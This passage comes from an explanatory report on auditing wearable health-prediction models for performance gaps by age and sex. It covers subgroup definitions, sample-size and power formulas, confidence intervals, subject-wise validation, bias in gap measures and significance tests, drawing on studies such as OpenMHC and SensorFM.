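*OpenMHC* has no recorded sex for about 11% of its participants. It leaves them out of the comparison of women and men but keeps them in the overall and age results, which is better than dropping them entirely. Its test of health predictions includes 343 women, 1,331 men and 88 people with no recorded sex. Those 88 would make up a fifth of the women if they were all women, but only 6% of the men if they were all men. The women's results are therefore much more sensitive to which participants have no recorded sex.

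The size of the "other" category probably depends heavily on the form used to record sex. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of "health age" from wearable data at Google. They list sex as other, unknown or not reported for 2.2% of the 22,748 people in one cohort, but for only 12 of the 96,957 people in another.

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a Google model trained on wearable data from five million people. The researchers evaluated it on another 13,985 people, of whom 388 (2.8%) were non-binary. The paper also lists 387 people of unknown gender but gives their share as 1.2%, which would be about 161 people. The correct number is probably 161, because the categories then add up to 13,985.

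A group of 388 may be large enough for a separate result, at least for common conditions. An auditor should not add the people of unknown gender to it. An "other" category can combine non-binary people, intersex people and people who skipped the question, and its average may not describe any of them.

### Pregnancy, menstrual phase and menopause

The label "female" also covers people in very different bodily states. Apple's combined model is good at recognising weeks around pregnancy, so pregnancy must change the signals considerably. Erturk and colleagues attribute this to changes in physiology and behaviour, including exercise and walking pattern. This is a good reason to test other health models during pregnancy, although it doesn't prove that they fail then.

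Studies that exclude pregnant women cannot test how well a model performs during pregnancy. Schipper and colleagues found this exclusion in 11 of the 186 PPG validation studies they reviewed. Apple does not intend its hypertension feature for use in pregnancy, so its comparison of women and men does not show how well the feature works for a pregnant wearer who leaves it on.

Skin temperature and resting heart rate rise slightly after ovulation, and SensorFM uses skin temperature and heart rate as inputs. An auditor can compare windows from the same woman before and after ovulation, which removes differences between women from the comparison.

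Menopause is harder to separate from age. It usually comes at around 50, close to the start of the oldest band in the behaviour-model study, so a performance gap between younger and older women could come from age, menopause or both. Recording menopausal status lets testers compare premenopausal and postmenopausal women of similar age. If men of the same ages show the same gap, menopause is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

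### Fair by age and by sex, but not by both

A model can perform equally well for women and men, and for younger and older people, but still fail for a particular combination of sex and age. Suppose each of the four cells in the middle of this table represents 100 people with hypertension.

| Sensitivity | Under 60 | 60 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Men | 70% | 90% | 80% |
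| Both sexes | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A watch can miss three times as many cases in older women as in younger women even when audits by sex alone and by age alone show no gap. Kearns and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Fairness gerrymandering can be deliberate or accidental.

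One proposal is to check a very large set of subgroups defined by combinations of attributes. It compares the share of people a model flags and the false-positive rate, but the same reasoning applies to sensitivity. The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which a subgroup can require, exclude or ignore, give 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 subgroups.

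Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance even when no rule predicts perfectly. In an audit, the rule would pick out people whom the model treats differently. The problem is computationally hard in the worst case, although *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes it as manageable with standard machine-learning methods.

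This difficulty doesn't arise in an audit by age and sex alone, because four age bands and two sexes give only eight groups. The usual problem is that some groups contain too few people.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also describes a 2019 follow-up that tested common methods for making models fairer. The methods often equalised results for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Even if a maker has corrected a model for age and then for sex, an auditor still needs to check groups such as older women.

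### Who is in the data

Many studies have no older participants to put in an age band. Schipper and colleagues looked at 112 PPG validation studies that did not exclude older adults and reported enough detail about age. In the median study, 0% of participants were 65 or over, and the middle half of studies ranged from 0% to 8%.

Schipper and colleagues estimated these percentages from each study's mean age and standard deviation, assuming that ages were normally distributed. In a study with a mean age of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, a 65-year-old is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated share of older adults is about 0.02%. They rounded estimates below one participant to zero, and the median study had 30 participants. They think the method is more likely to overestimate the number of older adults than to underestimate it.

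In the studies with suitable data, an estimated 1,290 of 6,367 participants (20%) were older adults, but 1,247 of them were in studies of patients, leaving about 43 in all the other studies. Pooling the studies to compare age groups would therefore mostly compare healthy younger people with older patients.

Women made up 43% of participants on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points across studies. In 102 of 179 studies, women and men each made up at least 40% of participants. Another 46 studies had mostly men, 17 had mostly women, 11 had only men, and 3 had only women. Schipper and colleagues could not examine combinations such as older women because the studies did not report enough information.

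Even very large datasets can have the same problem. The table shows the ages of the people whose data Google used for SensorFM. The last column gives the paper's US census figures, rescaled to adults only.

| Age | Pretraining | Evaluation | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 38.7% | 40.0% | 39% |
| 40–59 | 35.3% | 45.1% | 33% |
| 60–79 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 23% |
| 80 and over | 2.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

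SensorFM's pretraining data include 104,315 people aged 80 or over, but its evaluation data include only 19. This is probably mainly because two of the three evaluation studies, including the one on heart and metabolic health, admitted nobody over 80, and the third admitted nobody over 88. SensorFM may have learned a fair amount about very old people's signals, but the evaluation can't show how well it works for them.

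*The Kids Are Alright (But the Elderly Aren't in the Data)* (Howie, 2026) points out that the SensorFM paper doesn't report the model's performance by demographic group. It cites a survey in which 47% of UK adults aged 25 to 34 owned a smartwatch, compared with 19% of those aged 55 or over. Studies that recruit existing owners will therefore tend to include few older people.

Schipper and colleagues recommend equal numbers of participants in each group for comparing groups, and the target population's proportions for estimating overall performance. An auditor can do both by recruiting extra older people, then weighting each age band's results by its share of real users to estimate overall performance.

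Howie describes a 2020 test that recruited 20 younger and 20 older adults. Agreement between a Garmin tracker's heart rates and the reference was 0.92 in the younger group and 0.80 in the older group, although the tracker met the usual accuracy threshold overall. As with the ICC, the lower figure could be partly due to a narrower range of heart rates in the older group.

### OpenMHC's results by age and sex

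*OpenMHC* reports a skill score for each group. The score is the percentage by which a model reduces error compared with a simple reference method, averaged over many outcomes or signals. The table shows one or two models for each kind of task.

| Task and model | Under 40 | 40 and over | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health prediction, XGBoost (decision trees) | 9.6 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
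| Health prediction, a rebuilt version of Apple's behaviour model | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Filling gaps in a day's data, LSM-2 (a neural network) | 61.3 | 61.4 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| Forecasting the next day, fine-tuned Chronos-2 (a neural network) | 34.6 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 37.3 |

Of the two health-prediction models, the one that scores higher in women scores lower in men, and the intervals are wide. The 95% interval for XGBoost's score is about 9 to 23 in women and 8 to 13 in men.

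The results for filling gaps look more consistent, since women score lowest of the four groups for 14 of 15 methods. But these 14 results are not independent, because all the methods were tested on the same 343 women. In forecasting, people under 40 score lower than older people for eight of the nine methods, the opposite of what an auditor worried about older users might expect.

None of these scores directly compares accuracy between groups, because *OpenMHC* calculates the reference method's error separately within each group. Suppose the reference method has an error of 50 in women and 40 in men, and a model reduces these to 40 and 32. The skill score is 20% for both groups, although the model's error is still 25% larger in women. The scores are useful for choosing a model for a particular group, but an audit also requires the model's error in each group.

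### Choosing subgroups before testing

An auditor can settle the groups in the following order, before seeing any of the model's results.

1. Write down whom the device is for, including the minimum age and any excluded states such as pregnancy. If older people are likely to use it, the study should have no upper age limit.
2. Fix the age bands using clinical risk and any reason to expect a failure. For a hypertension alert, 22–39, 40–59, 60–74 and 75 or over would be a sensible start. Use the same bands in every table.
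3. Choose the form of the age curve, including the knots, and the ages at which to report its value.
4. Ask about sex assigned at birth and gender separately, and record pregnancy, menstrual phase and menopausal status where they could affect the signal. Decide how to report people with missing or other answers.
5. List the combinations to test. Every age band by sex is a good minimum, with further attributes only where earlier evidence or physiology gives a reason.
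6. Count the people with and without the condition in each cell. If a cell is too small, recruit more people or state that the study can't test it. Merging bands at this stage does not bias the tests, because the counts don't reveal how the model performed, but it can still hide a failure.
7. Name the few comparisons that will decide the verdict and label the rest exploratory. Publish the plan with a date, so that readers can check it against the final tables.

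## How many people does each subgroup need?

The number of people a subgroup needs depends on the metric. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cases in the subgroup, so adding healthy people doesn't improve it. The precision of a specificity estimate depends on the number of people without the condition, and the precision of a positive predictive value estimate depends on the number of alerts.

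Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for this. For a sensitivity *s* and a prevalence *p*, the number of people is

$$N = \frac{s(1-s)}{SE^2 \times p}$$

where *SE* is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For specificity, *s* becomes the specificity and *p* becomes 1 − *p*. Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% interval no more than 10 points wide, which means a standard error of about 2.6 points. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and prevalence is 5%, the formulas give 2,766 people for sensitivity but only 146 for specificity. Both totals contain about 138 of the people who matter for the metric.

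A large dataset can contain few cases in some subgroups. Herlihy and colleagues evaluated a model on 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Of these, 620 were women over 80, and only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. In each group, the number who returned to hospital within 30 days would be smaller still, and that number determines how precisely sensitivity can be estimated.

### An interval for a small group

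Suppose a watch detects hypertension in 18 of 20 older women who have it, a sensitivity of 90%. The simplest 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 6.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 77% to 103%, although sensitivity can't exceed 100%. If the watch detected hypertension in all 20 women, the standard error would be zero and both ends of the interval would be 100%, even though 20 women are too few to be certain of the sensitivity.

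The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every possible true sensitivity *P* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from *P* itself:

$$|\hat{p} - P| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed sensitivity and *n* is the number of cases. Solving for *P*, with *z* = 1.96, gives the two limits:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.900 + 0.096 \pm 0.163}{1.192}$$

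The interval for 18 of 20 is about 70% to 97%, so the watch could be missing anywhere from 3% to 30% of these women. For 20 of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%.

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free toolbox for auditing medical-imaging models, uses Wilson intervals for sensitivity and specificity. Whittle and colleagues suggest the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two detected and two missed cases before the calculation and gives a similar range.

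When a model detects 90 of 100 cases, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity narrows to 83–94%, and when it detects 180 of 200, the interval is 85–93%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many cases. The youngest age band for heart failure in Apple's behaviour model had about 29 cases, so its interval at this sensitivity would be more than 20 percentage points wide.

### Telling two groups apart

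The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a test at the 5% level, which wrongly reports a gap in 5% of audits where there is none. For two groups with true sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂, and an average of *s̄*, the number of cases in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})} + 0.84\sqrt{s_1(1-s_1) + s_2(1-s_2)}\right]^2}{(s_1 - s_2)^2}$$

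The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For sensitivities of 90% and 80%, the formula gives (0.990 + 0.421)² / 0.01, or about 199 cases per group. If 5% of people have the condition, each group needs 199 / 0.05 = 3,980 people.

| Sensitivities | Gap | Cases per group | People per group at 5% prevalence | People per group at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
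| 90% and 85% | 5 points | 686 | 13,720 | 3,430 |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 199 | 3,980 | 995 |
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | 62 | 1,240 | 310 |

Halving the gap to be detected more than triples the number of cases needed. With 50 cases per group, an audit would detect a 10-point gap only about 29% of the time. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, many studies that test a model on new data are too small to be reliable, and an audit divides the same data further. If recruiting more people is impossible, partial pooling is one alternative.

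*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a slightly simpler formula, which requires 197 cases per group for a 10-point gap. The formula also allows for a tolerance, a gap the auditor will accept. It divides by the square of the difference between the true gap and the tolerance, so showing that a 10-point gap exceeds a 5-point tolerance takes four times as many cases, about 785 per group.

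Singh and colleagues show that a study needs the fewest people in total when it recruits each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its metric. For sensitivity, this standard deviation is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*p*), where *s* is the sensitivity and *p* is the prevalence. The invented watch in the first section has a sensitivity of 85% in women and 95% in men, and prevalence is 16% in women and 24% in men. The standard deviations are therefore 0.89 for women and 0.44 for men, so the best mix is about two women for every man. This mix needs 1,405 people for 80% power, compared with 1,562 for equal numbers. The invented study, with 500 women and 500 men, had a power of about 61%.

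All of these calculations require a guess at the sensitivities before the audit has measured them. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the guess on earlier audits, the developers' own data or a small pilot study. Trying a few plausible values is sensible, since the number of people needed changes a lot with the size of the gap between the sensitivities.

### Why windows can't stand in for people

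A study of 50 people can easily produce 10,000 windows, but using 10,000 as the sample size in the formulas above would overstate how much information the study provides. Windows from one person come from the same heart and skin, with the watch worn the same way, so if the model misreads one, it will probably misread many of the others. A second window from the same person therefore adds less information than a first window from someone new.

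The design effect measures how much information this costs. If each person contributes *m* windows, it is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two windows from the same person. If *ρ* is 0, windows from one person are no more alike than windows from different people. If *ρ* is 1, the model gets either all of a person's windows right or all of them wrong. Dividing the number of windows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent windows that would be equally informative.

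With 200 windows from each of 50 people and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7. The effective sample size is 10,000 / 60.7, or about 165. At an accuracy of 90%, the 95% interval is ±4.6 percentage points. Treating the 10,000 windows as independent would give ±0.6 points.

Recording each person for longer barely helps. With 400 windows per person, the effective sample size rises from 165 to 166, and it can never exceed 50 / 0.3 = 167. Recruiting 100 people with 100 windows each keeps the total at 10,000 windows but raises the effective sample size to 326.

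Only windows from people with the condition count toward sensitivity. If 5 of the 50 people have hypertension, their 1,000 windows provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. If the device gives one alert per person, as in the hypertension example, the table of cases above applies directly.

### Resampling people

Unlike the design effect, a bootstrap that resamples people doesn't require a value for *ρ* or assume that everyone contributes the same number of windows. For the gap in sensitivity between women and men, the bootstrap works as follows.

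1. Keep all of each person's windows together, so that the person is the unit.
2. Draw women at random from the test data, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original group. With three women, A, B and C, one draw might give A, C and C.
3. Do the same for the men.
4. Take every window from the people in the draw. If someone appears twice, count all of their windows twice.
5. Calculate the sensitivity for women, the sensitivity for men and the gap between them.
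6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 2,000 times and sort the gaps. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

Some draws may contain nobody with the condition, which leaves sensitivity undefined. Drawing people with the condition separately from those without it prevents this. Sutariya and Petersen do much the same for the AUROC in small samples.

The bootstrap can't create variation that the data don't contain. If the watch detects every case in a group, every draw gives 100% and the interval has no width. A Wilson interval is better in this situation if there is one result per person. The bootstrap interval also has no width when a group has only one member, because every draw contains that same person, even though we can learn almost nothing about the rest of the group from one person.

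### Keeping training and test people apart

Splitting one person's windows between the training and test data causes another problem, because the model can learn to recognise the person and reproduce their diagnosis.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain this with four imaginary people and a model that detects Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed predicts the disease poorly here, and Saeb and colleagues put accuracy in a new person at roughly 50%. But if the model was trained on other recordings from the same four people, it can learn that the person who walks at 0.4 is healthy, and its accuracy is 100%.

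They then tested the effect on real phone data from 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. The data consisted of 10,299 windows of 2.56 seconds. In record-wise validation, which assigns each window to training or testing at random, the error rate was about 2%, even with data from only two people. In subject-wise validation, which puts all of a person's windows in either training or testing, the error rate was 27% with two people and 7% to 9% with 30.

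Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. The 28 that used record-wise validation had a median error of 5.6%, less than half the 13.0% in the papers that used subject-wise validation. The two sets of papers studied different problems, so the validation method may not explain the whole difference, but the phone data show that it can have a very large effect.

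Record-wise validation could also hide a performance gap between age groups. If a dataset includes only five people over 75, a model may learn to recognise each of them from their training windows and do well on their test windows. It could still do worse on a sixth person over 75, because it hasn't seen that person's data and has had few similar people to learn from.

A watch sold to the public has to work for people who were never in its training data, so its model should be tested on people whose data was left out of training entirely. This is called subject-wise validation. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Varoquaux makes a similar argument for models meant for new patients. Little argues in the same paper that leaving out all of a person's data can remove part of the pattern the model needs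 to learn, so the measured error may be too high. That is a fair point about what a model could learn from complete data, but a watch has the same difficulty with new wearers. If a device instead adapts to each wearer over time, the right test is to train on a person's earlier recordings and test on later ones.

Little's other objection is harder to dismiss. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the people with the condition, a model can use signs of ageing to tell them apart, and subject-wise validation won't reveal this. Researchers still need to compare people of similar age, as the vowel-recording study of COPD did.

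### Enough people to train on

The training data must also include enough people from each group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate in advance how precise a model's risk estimates will be for different kinds of people. One example predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no characteristics. Standard criteria for the model's overall performance require 453 people. With that sample size, the roughly 2% of people with one combination of characteristics would have an estimated risk of 49%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every interval to at most 10 percentage points would take 9,126 people.

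Riley and colleagues don't think such a large study is always necessary. If doctors offer preventive treatment above a risk of 6%, every risk in an interval from 28% to 70% leads to the same decision. Precision matters most for groups whose risks are close to the threshold.

Their other example, a model of kidney injury in intensive care, shows that an overall average can hide imprecise predictions for a small group. When the model is trained on data from 795 people and uses ethnicity as an input, the average interval is 17 points wide overall, 13 points for White patients and 35 points for Asian patients, who make up about 2% of the data. When the model doesn't use ethnicity, the widths are about equal. But if it ignores a real difference between groups, its predictions can still be less accurate for one of them, even when the intervals are equally wide.

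The same reasoning applies to age and sex. A model that treats women over 80 differently from everyone else needs enough of them in its training data to learn the difference. Riley and colleagues' calculation is for logistic regression, and they note that more flexible machine-learning methods often need more data.

### Why the largest gap is too large

An audit with several age bands often reports the difference between the best band and the worst, which tends to exaggerate the true gap. Suppose a watch has a true sensitivity of 90% in all four age bands, with 36 cases in each. The standard error in each band is then 5 percentage points. By chance, some bands will score above 90% and others below it, so the audit will report a gap between the highest and lowest scores even though the true gap is zero.

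If errors are normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest group results is 2.06 standard errors (about 10 points) with four groups and 2.85 (about 14 points) with eight. Splitting each of the four age bands by sex to make eight groups would leave only 18 cases in each. The standard error would then rise to 7 points and the expected gap to about 20, even though the watch works equally well for everyone.

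This also makes it unfair to compare gaps across attributes. If the model performs equally well for everyone and each subgroup's estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the expected gap is about 6 points between two sexes and about 10 points between the best and worst of four age bands. An auditor could easily conclude, wrongly, that age matters more than sex.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the largest-minus-smallest gap, and found that all of them are biased upwards. Their correction uses the variance between groups, because its bias is easy to calculate. On average, the observed variance exceeds the true one by the average squared standard error, so they subtract that:

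$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(Y_k - \bar{Y})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} SE_k^2$$

Here *K* is the number of groups, *Y*ₖ is the result in group *k*, and *Ȳ* is the average of the results. If the answer is negative, it is set to zero.

Suppose four age bands have sensitivities of 95%, 92%, 88% and 85%, each with a standard error of 5 points. The observed variance is (25 + 4 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 19.3. Subtracting 25, the square of the standard error, gives −5.7, which is set to zero. The 10-point gap between the highest and lowest sensitivities is no larger than chance would produce. With sensitivities of 98%, 92%, 84% and 78%, the observed variance is 77.3 and the corrected variance is 52.3. The square root of 52.3 is 7.2, so the true sensitivities probably differ from their average by about 7 points.

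An interval for this variance needs a second correction. The data already contain sampling error, and each bootstrap draw adds roughly the same amount again. For each draw, Lum and colleagues therefore subtract

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\left(2-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{R_k(1-R_k)}{n_k}$$

where *R*ₖ is the group's result in that draw and *n*ₖ is its number of cases. For all but the smallest groups, this is about twice the first correction.

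The table shows how often the method's 95% intervals contained the true variance in simulated data with 5,000 people split into 100 groups of equal size.

| True performance | No correction | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all groups | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Different between groups | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

Lum and colleagues also applied the method to real data, using a model trained to predict from US census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Without corrections, the model's sensitivity appeared to vary significantly between eight age groups. With both corrections, the interval included zero, so the variation was no longer significant. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, and groups that small add a lot of noise.

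Lum and colleagues' correction assumes one result per person. When each person contributes several windows of sensor data, an auditor should estimate the standard errors with a bootstrap that resamples people. The usual formula for a percentage treats the windows as independent, so it would give standard errors that are too small and make the correction too weak.

### Fifteen thousand windows from nine students

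In *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tried to estimate how attentive students were from smartwatch and camera data. Experts had rated each student's attention from 1 to 5. The researchers split the dataset's 57 students into separate groups, with 39 for training, 9 for validation (choosing settings) and 9 for the final test, so no student's data appeared in more than one group.

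The nine test students contributed 15,636 windows of ten seconds. A new window began every second, so consecutive windows shared nine of their ten seconds. Six of the students were women and three were men. The four age groups contained three, two, three and one. (Software had guessed age and gender from the students' faces, so some may even be in the wrong group.)

The best model's mean absolute error was 0.283 points. Its error differed by 0.126 points between the best and worst age groups, and by 0.015 between women and men. Fragkiadakis and colleagues point out that having four age groups makes an extreme result more likely. The age gap is between the oldest group, which had one student and the lowest error, and a middle group, which had two or three people and the highest error.

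They then retrained the model with a penalty for unequal errors, once for gender and once for age. The table shows the gaps in mean absolute error.

| Gap | Validation, no penalty | Validation, with penalty | Test, no penalty | Test, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Age | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.150 |

Both gaps shrank in the validation students but grew in the test students. Fragkiadakis and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by how well it reduced the gap in validation, so some improvement there was to be expected even if the penalty did nothing useful.

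To check whether an unlucky split was responsible, the researchers divided the students in ten different ways. The age penalty reduced the gap among validation students in nine of the ten splits, but among test students in only two. The gender penalty reduced it in six splits for validation students and three for test students. This is decent evidence that the penalties didn't work reliably for new people in this dataset. It doesn't show that such penalties never work, because a group of one to three students is too small to show whether an improvement is real.

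The published uncertainties are also easy to misread. The age gap of 0.126 has a standard deviation of 0.015, but this measures only how much the gap varied when the researchers trained the same model ten times from different random starting points. They tested all ten versions on the same nine students, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the gap would change with nine different students.

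## How do you test whether a gap is real, or absent?

The invented watch from the first section detects hypertension in 85% of the women who have it and 95% of the men. With only 80 women and 120 men, chance could produce a gap even if the watch worked equally well for both sexes. A statistical test calculates how often a gap at least this large would occur in that case. The table also splits the same 200 people by age.

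| Detected | Under 60 | 60 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 29 of 32 (91%) | 39 of 48 (81%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Men | 45 of 48 (94%) | 69 of 72 (96%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| Both sexes | 74 of 80 (92.5%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 182 of 200 (91%) |

The right test depends on the metric. Each one starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the data may contradict.

| Metric | Test | Null hypothesis | Main assumption |
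|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity | Two-proportion test, or Fisher's exact test | Both groups have the same true value | One result per person |
| AUROC | Unpaired DeLong test or bootstrap | Both groups have the same AUROC | Different people in each group |
| Correctness by age and sex together | Logistic regression | The gap by sex is the same at every age | The model has the right form |
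| Any metric | Permutation test | Depends on how the test shuffles the data | People are independent of one another |

For a numeric output such as pulse rate, an auditor can average each person's errors and compare the groups with Welch's t-test, which allows errors to vary more in one group than in the other.

### Comparing two percentages

The two-proportion test begins by assuming that both sexes share the overall sensitivity of 91%. The standard error of the gap is then

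$$\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.09 \times \left(\frac{1}{80} + \frac{1}{120}\right)} = 0.041$$

The observed gap of 0.10 is 2.42 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.016.

This calculation uses an approximation that is poor when a group has only a few missed or detected cases. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It holds the number of missed cases at 18 and calculates how often 18 people drawn at random from the 200 would include 12 women, or another number at least as unlikely. This probability, the p-value, is 0.022.

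An interval for the gap is more informative than either p-value. Its standard error no longer assumes equal sensitivities, so each group contributes its own term:

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{80} + \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{120}}$$

The resulting interval is 1.3 to 18.7 percentage points, so the gap could be trivial or very large. The watch misses women 3 times as often as men, and the interval for that ratio is 1.2 to 7.7.

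The same test on positive predictive value gives a p-value of 0.02, although most of that gap comes from the lower rate of hypertension among the women. A small p-value makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

### Overlapping intervals

Checking whether two groups' intervals overlap, as many readers do, can miss a significant difference. The Wilson interval for sensitivity is 76% to 91% in women and 90% to 98% in men. These intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is significant in both tests.

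The men's interval extends 5.5 points below their estimate, and the women's extends 6.2 points above theirs, so the intervals overlap unless the gap exceeds the sum, 11.7 points. But the two estimates are rarely that far off in opposite directions in the same study. The uncertainties combine as √(5.5² + 6.2²) = 8.3 points, which is less than the observed gap of 10.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives a more striking example, in which the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap but a direct test of the difference has a p-value of 0.03. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, though, the difference is significant at the 5% level. A reader who has only a chart could look at 84% intervals instead. In simulations reported in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether these intervals overlap was roughly equivalent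 to a 5% test. Calculating the interval for the gap itself is better and takes one line.

### Comparing two AUROCs

DeLong's method estimates the uncertainty of an AUROC from how much each person contributes to it. In the earlier AUROC example, the five men with the condition score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40, and the five men without it score 48, 45, 35, 30 and 22.

1. For each man with the condition, find the share of men without it whom he outscores: 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.6. The average is the AUROC, 0.92, and the variance is 0.032.
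2. For each man without the condition, find the share of men with it who outscore him: 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. The variance is 0.012.
3. Divide each variance by its number of people and add the results: 0.032/5 + 0.012/5 = 0.0088. The square root, 0.094, is the standard error.

The ten women in that example have the same AUROC and standard error as the men, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.0088 + 0.0088) = 0.13. The observed gap is zero, but its interval extends about 0.26 in each direction, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether the model ranks both sexes equally well.

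Adding the two variances is correct because the groups contain different people. This is called an unpaired comparison in software. The paired version is for two models tested on the same people, so it would be wrong here. *pROC*, a package for the statistical language R, also offers a bootstrap test, which divides the observed difference between the AUROCs by the standard deviation of the resampled differences.

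A reader can do a rough unpaired test by hand using published 95% confidence intervals. The heart model EchoNext-Mini had an AUROC of 0.773 in patients under 65 and 0.751 in those aged 65 to 79. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.0033 and 0.0038. The gap of 0.022 is about 4.3 times its standard error, far larger than chance would normally produce.

All these tests can go badly wrong when they treat related results as independent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined cross-validation, in which researchers train a model several times and test it on a different part of the data each time. They simulated pairs of models with equal expected performance. The two most common tests wrongly found a difference in about 19% of comparisons instead of 5%, and in 77% when the cross-validation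 was repeated 30 times. Their simulations compared models, but an audit makes the same mistake if it treats repeated runs on the same people as new evidence. Testing one finished model on people whose data were not used to develop it avoids the problem.

### Age and sex in one model

In the invented data, the gap by sex is significant at 60 and over (p = 0.009) but not under 60 (p = 0.60). Concluding that the watch fails older women in particular would require a separate test of whether the gap differs between the age groups, because two p-values can differ a lot even when the gaps are the same. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* describes two trials that both find an effect of exactly 3, but the p-value is 0.13 in one and 0.003 in the other, which is more precise.

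A logistic regression can test whether the gap changes with age. For window *j* from person *i*, the log-odds that the model is correct are

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{woman}_i + \beta_2\,\text{older}_i + \beta_3\,(\text{woman}_i \times \text{older}_i) + u_i$$

The variables "woman" and "older" are 1 or 0. The interaction coefficient *β*₃ measures how much the sex gap differs between the age groups, and the null hypothesis is that it equals zero. To test for gaps in sensitivity, an auditor fits the model only to people with the condition. A smooth age curve can replace "older".

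The random effect *u*ᵢ gives each person their own baseline, so that 200 windows from one wearer don't count as 200 people. Analysts usually assume that these baselines follow a normal distribution. The other coefficients then compare people with the same baseline, such as a woman and a man, and the odds ratios tend to be further from 1 than those for whole groups. Auditors should therefore convert the results into an average sensitivity for each group.

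The invented watch gives one result per person, so the analysis needs no random effect. Women's odds of detection are 0.64 times men's under 60 and 0.19 times men's at 60 and over. The second ratio divided by the first is 0.29, with an interval from 0.03 to 2.5 and a p-value of 0.26. The data are compatible with a much larger gap at older ages, but also with the same gap at every age. Interactions are hard to measure because the estimate depends on all four age and sex groups, and here three of them contain only three missed cases each.

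### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test, like the one in the South Korean anxiety study, shuffles group labels between people and doesn't require a formula for the metric's distribution. In each shuffle, all of a person's windows must get the same label.

The simplest permutation test shuffles the group labels, which makes the two groups alike in everything, including how common the condition is. It therefore tests a stronger null hypothesis than most auditors intend. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can produce false alarms. In one simulated example with two groups of 200 people, about 80% of one group and 20% of the other had positive outcomes, and the model detected 90% of these in both groups. Sensitivity was equal, but the simple test found a gap in 12.2% of simulations instead of 5%.

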